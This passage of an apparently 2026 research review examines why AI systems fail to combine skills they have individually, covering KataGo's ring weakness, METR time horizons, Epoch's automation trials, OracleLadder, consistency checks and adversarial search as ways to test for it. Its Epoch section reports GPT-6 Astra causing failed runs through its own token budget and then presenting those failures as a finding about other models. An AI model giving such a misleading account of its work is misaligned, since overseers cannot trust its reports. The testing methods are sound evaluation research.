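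A harder objection is that Picbreeder's networks are unusual in more than how they learned. People chose the pictures at every generation, and the breeding also shaped the networks' wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept a bred network's wiring but reset most of its weights and trained them by gradient descent. The retrained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical internal patterns. They got a similar result from an ordinary trained network by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and retraining the rest, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. Other ways of removing the same number of weights didn't work, and neither did networks that were too shallow or too deep. Gradient descent can therefore find more orderly solutions if the wiring is right, though it did not match the original Picbreeder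 networks.

Human taste isn't essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures instead of people. One picture from that run, a skull, changed fairly smoothly when the researchers altered the weights of the network that drew it, but no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

The evidence from large language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it gave the correct answer, 9, in all three attempts. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it gave 10 every time. They take this as evidence that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, which could mean that it has one procedure for all objects or that its separate procedures now cover more of them. The hypothesis is hard to test by behaviour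 alone, because correct answers can't rule out fragmentation and wrong answers can have other causes.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence from newer models. Researchers have found regular internal structures for counting, colours and the days of the week in language models, which suggests that models may form unified representations of well-covered topics. But in one study, GPT-5's ability to follow instructions dropped by 18.3% when researchers changed a prompt without changing its meaning.

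Sheppard and colleagues also trained small networks with an extra penalty for internal activity that a second network compresses poorly. This made the internal pictures of a butterfly network more regular. On a task of division with remainders, a transformer trained with the extra penalty typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve unseen problems as one trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. This suggests that regular internal structure can help a network generalise, though the evidence so far comes only from small networks. Two of the four authors, Lehman and Stanley, also helped propose the original hypothesis, so independent replication would be valuable.

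### Which explanations are compatible?

The four explanations are compatible in their moderate forms. Rarity determines how much a full rule would reduce the loss, and the number of distant pieces affects how hard the rule is to find. The training task determines whether the loss depends on the rule at all. Fragmentation is more a description of what a network may end up with when the other conditions are unfavourable than a rival cause.

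Large rings in Go fit this combination well. They are rare, self-play may not test them often, and Wu's account of liberty counting would explain why the right rule is hard to learn. KataGo's partial fixes are what the fragmentation hypothesis predicts, although nobody has yet shown that the network stores them as separate mechanisms.

The stronger versions of these explanations conflict with the evidence. Rarity alone can't explain the failures on Nim or the loop task. Gradient descent doesn't always produce fragmentation, because Detkov and Thomson's networks learned rules that held for unseen moves once the middle state was hidden during training. Similarly, the same kind of training led the orbit models to Kepler's picture or Newton's, depending on how much of the past the network had access to.

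None of the four explains the failure on repeating actions. If doing an action three times always returns to the start, two moves are enough to work out the third. The networks did well at learning that the order of two actions doesn't matter, even though that requires three moves. Examples were plentiful and the middle states were hidden. Detkov and Thomson also tried paths of up to eight moves, long enough to return to the start, but accuracy stayed at chance.

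## Do the strongest models still have the gap on whole projects?

An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a code editor to work on a task and decides for itself what to do next. By late 2026, agents were finishing projects much longer than any task in the controlled studies, so if models were generally unable to combine parts, that should be visible in the agents' results.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now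 double about every 3.6 months.

A model can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A model that did every piece well but couldn't combine them would fail at this, so the 27-hour figure is good evidence against a general gap in software work.

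The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be as high as 62 hours or as low as 12, which is still a long time to keep a project coherent.

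### A proof with no weak link

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in her field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, published that month. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that can have any number of dimensions, grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions.

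The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every inference in a proof, so one invalid step would have made it fail. Luck can't explain this kind of success. If a system had an independent 95% chance of getting each step of a 500-step proof right, it would get the whole proof right less than once in 100 billion tries.

But the composition gap is a failure rate, and a single proof isn't enough to measure it. A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300, and Lean will identify the correct proof. The Hirsch disproof therefore shows that AI can combine a great many steps correctly, but not that it does so reliably.

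### Work that a person has to judge

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own jobs. Its October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over.

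In a second round in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so those benchmarks don't measure something that matters in this work.

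The "none on any task" result is less bad than it sounds. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the remaining tasks were partly selected for being too hard. The standard is also strict. A model that independently met each of a task's 20 criteria 82% of the time would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. A model could therefore fail every task without having any particular difficulty combining the parts.

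The individual failures are more informative than the scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This looks like a failure to combine what it knew, because Astra had chosen the budget, could see the missing answers, and surely knows what happens when a model runs out of tokens. Asking it about each of these separately would show whether that is right.

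The other failures are harder to classify, and the right-hand column is a judgement rather than something Epoch measured.

| What the models did | Most likely problem |
|---|---|
| Relied on their first attempts | Effort |
| Reused existing ideas | Originality |
| Preferred their own output to better human work | Taste |
| Crammed too much into a graphic, despite many examples of Epoch's style | Taste, or failing to draw a pattern from the examples |
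| Suggested promising research directions but not workable experiments | Missing skill or integration |
| Struggled to pick out the key findings | Integration or taste |

Picking out the key findings is the strongest candidate for integration after Astra's pilot experiment, because how much one result matters depends on all the others and on the question. But picking them out also requires knowing what readers care about, which a model could get wrong even if it understood every result.

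Mollick (2026) reached a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He found that it is still much worse than people in important areas, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes its weaknesses harder to describe.

METR's own tests suggest that the gap comes more from poor judgement than from failing to combine the parts of a task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument doesn't take hours, so task length can't explain why models do worse at it.

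### Slips or a failure to combine?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple account of why agents fail at long tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional time horizon:

> chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

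Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take people 8.7 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data fairly well, and he suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can make the whole task fail. This is compounding error, with the risk counted per minute instead of per step. If agents also had trouble combining the pieces, the risk per minute should rise with the length of the task, because a longer task has more pieces to combine. If they could find and repair their mistakes, the risk per minute should fall as tasks get longer.

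METR normally runs each task six times. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its risk of failure per minute of task length were the same on every task, its chance of success in this range would be between 40% and 63%. Six runs at those odds would all end the same way for only 3–7% of tasks, compared with the roughly two-thirds METR observed.

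So most of GPT-5's failures came from something about particular tasks, which it failed every time, rather than from random slips. The cause could be a failure to combine skills, but it could also be a missing skill or a fault in the task, and only testing the parts separately could show which. Ord's curve may still describe the average over many tasks, because the average success rate can fall smoothly as tasks get longer even if hardly any single task follows the curve.

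Average success doesn't fall quite smoothly with task length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. It found that difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily with human time outside that range. Under Ord's model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would instead succeed on 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones. Human time is therefore a poor measure of how many chances for error a task contains, at least on short tasks.

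### Inside OpenAI

Real projects depart even further from the constant-risk model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines where the agents' performance was uneven. Its main figure, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

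Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. For September 2026, he puts the 80% time horizon implied by benchmark scores, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is reconstructed from Epoch's index, not measured by METR, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that large.

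The two OpenAI figures are hard to reconcile if the risk of failure per minute is constant. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete a three-hour task only 3.5% of the time, since 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of about that length. The figures may cover slightly different months and models, but that could hardly explain a thirteenfold difference.

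The most likely explanation is that many short requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions or missing background. This would weaken Naam's argument, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. If slightly more than a fifth of all requests were impossible, an agent that did everything else perfectly would have no 80% horizon. His comparison is still good evidence that benchmark horizons don't transfer to ordinary research work, but it is weak evidence of a composition gap, which should reduce success most on long tasks.

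### Following a plan for many steps

Projects require planning, knowledge and execution, so when a model fails, it's hard to tell which it lacked. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn the prompt listed some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model needed no plan of its own and no outside knowledge.

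Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on, which a constant risk of error wouldn't explain. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the history of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the history contained more of them. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and increasing model size alone didn't prevent it.

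These edited histories let us distinguish explanations that a final score can't. If errors are independent, accuracy on a late step should be the same whatever the history contains, but if earlier errors cause later ones, accuracy should recover once the history is clean. Any decline that remains with a clean history must have another cause, such as the length of the text or difficulty in keeping the pieces together. Sinha and colleagues found some decline with a clean history too, but the length of the text is the more likely cause because each step needed only the latest total and a few new numbers.

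Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not show self-conditioning, and GPT-5 could carry out more than a thousand steps in one response. Completing a thousand steps half the time requires about 99.93% accuracy per step. More recent results also suggest that simple execution is no longer the main obstacle. In APIFlow-Bench, GPT-5.5 completed chains of 20 linked operations about twice as often as it would have if errors at each step were independent.

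But the dictionary task doesn't test whether a model notices that its plan has gone wrong, which is what failed to happen in Astra's pilot experiment. Carrying out the remaining steps perfectly wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in the set-up and became evident only in the results.

### Does automatic checking close the gap?

Agents do best where a program can check the result, as with Lean proofs and METR's software tasks, and worst where a person has to judge it. One hypothesis is that automatic checking closes the gap. It could do this during training, by letting developers reward a model for complete solutions, or during the task, by letting the agent find its mistakes and try again.

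The second route greatly reduces compounding error. In the earlier 500-step example, each step has a 95% chance of success. If a checker catches every error and the agent gets up to three independent tries at each step, a step fails for good only 0.05³ of the time, or about once in 8,000. The agent then completes all 500 steps about 94% of the time, instead of almost never.

Every step can pass its check while the whole result is wrong, so catching a failure to combine steps requires checking the whole. This fits the training experiments by He and colleagues, in which models learned to combine skills far better when they were rewarded for combined tasks than for single skills.

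Automated checks can also hide the gap. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. A colleague might still send back code that passes all its tests. Some of agents' apparent advantage on checkable tasks may therefore come from how METR and others grade those tasks.

KataGo is the best evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. It trained on millions of games of Go, each ending in a final score that checks the whole game automatically and without error. It still misjudged rings of stones, because almost none of those games contained one and the score therefore rarely exposed the error.

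OpenAI's agents are a weaker counterexample. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Programs are usually easier to test automatically than a judgement about whether a training run is healthy, so we would expect the reverse under the hypothesis. However, inference code has to work within a large system, and a quick test may not show whether it does.

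Progress on tasks without a good check would also count against the hypothesis, and if models improved at them as quickly as at coding, checking could not be the main cause. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

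Comparing different kinds of work can't settle the question, because tasks that are hard to check also tend to have vaguer goals and need more background knowledge. A better experiment would give agents the same projects with and without an automatic checker, and have people grade all the results without knowing which agents had the checker. If the checker made no difference on projects whose parts the agents could already do, the hypothesis would be wrong about checking during the work. Testing its claim about training would require training two copies of a model on the same combined tasks, with automatic rewards for only one.

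## Which tests could reveal the gap before release?

A developer who judges a system by its average score can miss a fatal weakness if the situation that triggers it is rare. Suppose a Go program loses whenever a certain pattern appears, and the pattern appears in 1 of 2,000 ordinary games. The chance that 1,000 random games don't include it is

> (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61%. The developer would need about 6,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The average score gives no hint either. The pattern lowers the program's win rate by at most 0.05 points, while chance alone can easily move a 90% win rate measured over 1,000 games by a full point.

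A test with no failures can also miss a low failure rate. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 1,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In general, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

That limit holds only for the kind of games the developer sampled. Large rings are rare in ordinary Go, but an opponent who knows the ring attack can try to set one up in every game. Testers therefore have to choose inputs deliberately to find this sort of weakness.

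### Testing the steps, then the whole

The most direct method is to test a model on both the parts and the whole of the same problem. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called OracleLadder. A strong model, GPT-5.4, breaks a maths problem into intermediate steps and writes an answer to each. The researchers withhold the final step because its answer would reveal the solution to the whole problem.

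The model under test gets eight attempts at each remaining step on its own. It also gets eight attempts at the whole problem with no help, eight with a roadmap that lists the steps, and eight with the roadmap and all the intermediate answers. A step or problem counts as solved if at least one of the eight attempts is right. A fixed program grades the answers instead of a language model.

Each problem that a model can't solve unaided falls into one of five categories. The last column gives each category's share of all 354 problems, as a range across six models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

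| Solves every step alone? | Least help that solves the whole | Category | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Roadmap | Roadmap gap | 7–12% |
| Yes | Roadmap and answers | Step-execution gap | 2–7% |
| Yes | None of these is enough | Composition gap | 33–48% |
| No | Roadmap, or roadmap and answers | Missing-step gap | 2–4% |
| No | None of these is enough | Capability gap | 6–16% |

The composition gap was the largest category for every model. This definition is stricter than the one used with two-hop questions, because the model must also fail when it has all the intermediate answers. The gap is also measured as a share of all problems, rather than only those where the model got every step right. Under the two-hop definition, the same counts give a gap of 54% for gpt-oss-20b, the best of the six models, and 86% for Llama 3.3 70B, the worst.

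Wang, Ma and colleagues added three controls to test whether a roadmap helps simply because a longer prompt makes a model work more carefully. One 8-billion-weight model solved 96 of the problems without help, 96 with general advice to break the problem into steps, and 78 with a roadmap from a different problem. It solved 123 with the right roadmap, so the roadmap's content mattered. In the third control, the model received the right roadmap with wrong intermediate answers and still solved 119 problems, compared with 140 when the answers were right. It apparently ignored or corrected many of the wrong answers.

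The method can also show differences between training runs that are not clear from average scores. Two training runs from the same base model raised its score on a separate set of hard maths problems from 45% to 65% in the first run and 63% in the second. The number of problems in the composition gap fell from 171 to 155 in the first run, but only to 167 in the second.

### How much of that gap is real?

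The researchers picked the 354 problems from a pool of 2,000, keeping only those that an 8-billion-parameter base model never solved in full in eight attempts, though it solved every step at least once. Because the problems were chosen for showing the gap, the 33–48% figure doesn't measure how common such failures are in mathematics generally.

The result also depends on how a roadmap divides the problem into steps. When Wang, Ma and colleagues repeated the test on two other collections of maths problems, they didn't require the model to be able to solve the steps. The composition gap then contained none of 35 problems in one collection and 1 of 38 in the other. The model still failed many of the problems, but it almost always failed at least one step too. The roadmaps for these collections had about five steps per problem instead of two, so the model had more chances to fail the step test.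 In a separate check, a second model wrote finer roadmaps for 39 of the original problems. The model gpt-oss-20b had passed the step test on 35 of the 39 with the old roadmaps, but passed on only 2 with the new ones.

One success in eight attempts is also weak evidence that a model has mastered a step. A model that gets each of two steps right only 10% of the time has about a 32% chance of passing both step tests, but only a 1% chance of completing both steps in a single attempt. Supplying the intermediate answers partly guards against this, since the model no longer has to repeat steps it usually gets wrong.

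Grading errors can also inflate the measured gap. GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems in each model's composition gap and flagged 22–29% as probable grading errors, such as a correct answer in a form that the grading program couldn't read. Removing them leaves a gap of 24–37% of all problems. Two of the researchers also examined 100 problems that one model had failed at every level of help. They attributed 50 to an incomplete roadmap and 26 to a faulty reference answer, and judged only 18 to be real failures to combine the steps. Five of those 18 were later found to have faulty reference answers too. However, the two reviewers agreed on only 67 of the 100 problems, and their rule for settling disagreements favoured the other explanations, so 18 could also be too low.

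The 24–37% range is therefore best read as an upper limit, even for this set of problems. But some of the failures are genuine. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts. When it was then given both answers, it still failed the full problem in all eight attempts. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

None of the six models is close to the frontier of late 2026. The method is harder to use on frontier models because someone has to write correct roadmaps for problems that those models fail. A small coding trial suggests one way around this. The steps were helper functions, and the researchers accepted a roadmap only if the complete program built from it passed the problem's tests. Qwen3-8B passed in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41% with a plan and 89% with working helper functions. With the functions, it solved all ten problems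 at least once, so none of them fell in the composition gap.

### False gaps

A paired test can also indicate a gap that doesn't exist. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) played four audio models two spoken questions in a row and asked them to answer only one, identified by its background noise or by the speaker's gender or emotion. In 39 of 40 settings, accuracy was lower than when the models answered both questions, by 26.7 points on average.

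In the fortieth setting, formatting errors alone made the model appear unable to combine skills. When MiniCPM-o had to answer both maths questions, it got 88.5% right. When it had to pick one by the speaker's gender, it scored 26.3% with a program that looked for the answer in the required format, but 93.3% when another language model read the intended answer from the same replies.

In the other settings, some of the gap arises because the models were weak at individual parts of the task. They recognised a speaker's emotion only 36–49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so they couldn't reliably tell which question to answer.

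Ordinary errors on the parts of a task can also look like a failure to combine them. *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026) tested four older models on yes-or-no questions about chaotic systems. Without written reasoning, the models got 92–94% of single questions right, but they got every question right in only 67–76% of dialogues with three to six questions. If errors were independent, a model with 92% accuracy per question would get every question right in about 78% of three-question dialogues and 61% of six-question dialogues, so these results show no sign of difficulty beyond errors on individual questions.

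All four models also scored 0% on questions that combined several kinds of reasoning. This may not be an extreme case of the gap, because guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half right. Thomas reports that the models often assumed a one-way rule also works in reverse, which could produce a score of zero if that mistake led to the wrong answer on every question. A very small set of questions or a faulty answer key could also produce it.

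### Tests that need no answer key

Testers can check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other even when nobody knows the right answer, either because the system is better than any human or because the answer lies in the future. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and so must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Each forecast might look reasonable alone, but a contradiction between them would show that at least one is wrong, though not which.

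One test used chess, where Leela Chess Zero is far stronger than any human. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A novice could recognise that as a mistake. More search helped, but slowly. Eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 across several checks.

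For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues used four checks and counted how often the models broke each one badly.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording the question changes nothing | 31% | 13% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42% | 16% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

GPT-4 improved least on the last check, which joins four forecasts. This check's percentages aren't comparable with those of the others, because its formula counts smaller discrepancies as bad violations. But the formula was the same for both models, so the small improvement is still evidence that larger combinations of answers stayed difficult.

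In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant suspects bail based on their criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting test to ten checks and scored each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A bettor could sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever won, for a profit of 20 cents. The paper's scoring uses different betting rules but the same idea.

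The models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better. On some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9, but other checks gave little information about accuracy.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a loss. A computer can check all the combinations at once. If a set of answers passes, testers can stop looking for incoherence, because no further test of those same answers can find any. Coherent answers may still be badly wrong, as when a forecaster gives the Sahara a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day.

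### When consistency misleads

Newer models still contradict themselves when they answer related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news and found that its forecasts broke basic rules of probability. They trained a second model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts. The revisions reduced violations by 82–90% and forecasting error by 9.3%.

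By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models do very well on two simple checks. The checks compare possible outcomes of one event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. The models probably saw those outcomes side by side, which would have made the test much easier. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would be a better way to find contradictions.

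A consistency check also stops being a useful test once a developer optimises for it, because forecasts can become consistent without becoming much more accurate. Yuan and colleagues moved forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which removed every violation but reduced the error by only 2.8%. Having an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but increased the error by 4.0%. When Paleka and colleagues corrected forecasts to satisfy some of their checks, the forecasts became neither more accurate nor more consistent on the other checks.

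The biggest limitation of checking for consistency is that a system can be consistently wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across versions, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

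A second model helped less than one might hope because the two models shared 159 consistent errors, about three and a half times as many as independent mistakes would produce. The Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also all misjudged rings, so comparing their verdicts would have been falsely reassuring.

### Pairs that differ in one global property

A tester who suspects that a system ignores some global property can write two inputs that differ only in that property. Linguists call these minimal pairs. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces their systematic use on language models to a 2018 study by Marvin and Linzen. A later collection called BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs. A typical pair is "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie", and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

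Most such pairs test structure within a single sentence. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) adds strings of nested brackets and breaks them by swapping two brackets that are either close together or far apart. A system that looks only at short stretches can detect many of the close swaps, but it has to match brackets across the string to detect a distant one.

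Editing an example can spoil a test by making the example unusual. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared sentences from a model's training data with copies that differed by one content word. The models assigned the original a higher probability in 92–100% of pairs. They may have remembered the originals, but they may also have reacted to odd word choices, which a model can do even in a sentence it has never seen. A Go network might likewise react to an unusual arrangement of stones rather than to whether the ring is closed.

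The safest test pairs use the same pieces in both versions. For example, the two versions of the delivery log about Ana's parcel contain exactly the same sentences in a different order. If "Ana gave her parcel to Ben" comes before "Ben gave Carl the parcel he was carrying", Carl ends up with Ana's parcel. If the lines are swapped, Ben gave Carl a different parcel before he received Ana's, so Ben still has hers.

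Scoring should require correct answers to both questions in a pair. A system that finds the right lines but ignores their order will give the same answer to both, which scores 50% if the questions are graded separately and 0% if they are graded as pairs. Guessing randomly between Ben and Carl would get 25% of the pairs right.

Where reordering isn't possible, testers can use a set of four inputs instead. With the four figures made of three long lines, for example, you can't tell from either end link alone whether the lines are connected, so a system can't pass by recognising an edit.

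### What an adversary adds

Paired tests, consistency checks and minimal pairs all need someone to suspect where the weakness is. A tester who had never heard of the ring attack would probably not have written pairs about rings, whereas the trained adversary found the attack without any hint.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | What finding nothing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, then the whole | Correct answers to both | 16,992 attempts at whole problems per model in OracleLadder, plus the steps | The gap is small on problems like these |
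| Consistency checks | Rules that connect the answers | Low for each check | The answers fit together but may all be wrong |
| Minimal pairs | A suspected global property | Low once someone has written the pairs | The system handles this property in this form |
| Trained adversary | Very many queries and an automatic sign of failure | About 2,200 processor-days against KataGo | This search failed with this budget |

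The first three methods only require asking the system questions, so outsiders can use them. KataGo's attackers also needed its network's move probabilities, but not its weights. More access can make a search much more effective. In another legal test, Fluri and colleagues reworded one fact in a human rights case. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's verdict. When they used the model's internal attention scores to choose the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped.

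When a random test finds no failures, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably below about 3 divided by the number of trials. A failed adversarial attack is hard to interpret because the adversary's inputs aren't a random sample, so this rule doesn't apply. The result is evidence about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't put a number on the risk. For example, a tester who had stopped the adversary trained against KataGo during its long early stall might have declared the program safe.

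Adversarial search and consistency checks can also be combined. An adversarial search needs a measure of success. In Go, this is the score, but where no score exists, a broken consistency rule can be used instead. Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that Leela judged inconsistently, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the most promising positions. Over three runs, it found differences above 0.75 in Leela's evaluations for 0.08–0.2% of positions, against 0.01% in a random search. But it found fewer small differences, so random testing is still needed.

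### What developers publish

It is unclear whether any developer's 2026 system card, the safety and performance report that accompanies a new model, gives paired results for a whole task and its parts. The GraphWalks scores attributed to Anthropic's June card come close, because they compare collecting links with following them in the same kind of text. But they are two separate averages, so they don't show how often a model that could read every link on a path still failed to follow it. Developers who already test both skills could publish that number with little extra work by building both questions from the same links.

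### A possible test sequence

The following sequence for a developer combines these methods, but there is no record of how well the sequence itself works. The first six steps need no access to a model's internals.

1. List the parts of each task before testing, and have a second person or model divide the task independently. If the gap appears under only one division, it may come from the division.
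2. Test each part 60 times in several wordings and in the format that the whole task requires. If all 60 answers are right, the system is at least 95% reliable on that part, at 95% confidence.
3. Give the system the whole task with no help, with a roadmap, with the roadmap and all the intermediate answers, and with a roadmap from another task. Compare its unaided success rate with the product of its success rates on the parts. With 300 tasks whose parts it has mastered, a gap of 10% can be measured to within about 3.5 points.
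4. Have people read every failure in which all the parts were right, looking for faulty answer keys, unreadable formats and replies that ran out of tokens.
5. Write minimal pairs for each global property that can decide the answer, such as the order of events or whether a loop is closed. Include far more of the rare cases than ordinary use would produce.
6. Where there is no answer key, run consistency checks with each question in a fresh conversation. Keep some of the checks out of training altogether.
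7. Search automatically for more failures, starting from the ones already found, with a budget fixed in advance. After each fix, start a new search, because KataGo's defences repeatedly stopped the known attack and lost to the next variant.
8. Publish how many tasks had every part right, how many of those failed as a whole, how many failures independent slips would predict, and how much computation the search used, even if it found nothing.

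## Could examining a network's internals reveal the gap?

External tests reveal a failure only if a tester or an adversary finds an input that triggers it. An inspector who can see a network's activations can also check how the network arrives at its answers. For KataGo, the inspector would look for a quantity that depends on the whole ring of stones, such as its number of liberties or whether the chain closes. The network might compute such a quantity without using it, so the inspector would also have to show that changing the quantity changes KataGo's verdict. The network would also have to compute and use the quantity for rings of every size and in every part of the board. An inspection confined to corners would not reveal that a network tracked small rings there but failed to track large ones in the centre.

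### Two boards, one stone apart

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of such a quantity in the 2022 KataGo network. They made pairs of nearly identical boards, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. One pair came from a game between a team member and KataGo, and changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect which groups would survive, how many liberties they had or which moves were best. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

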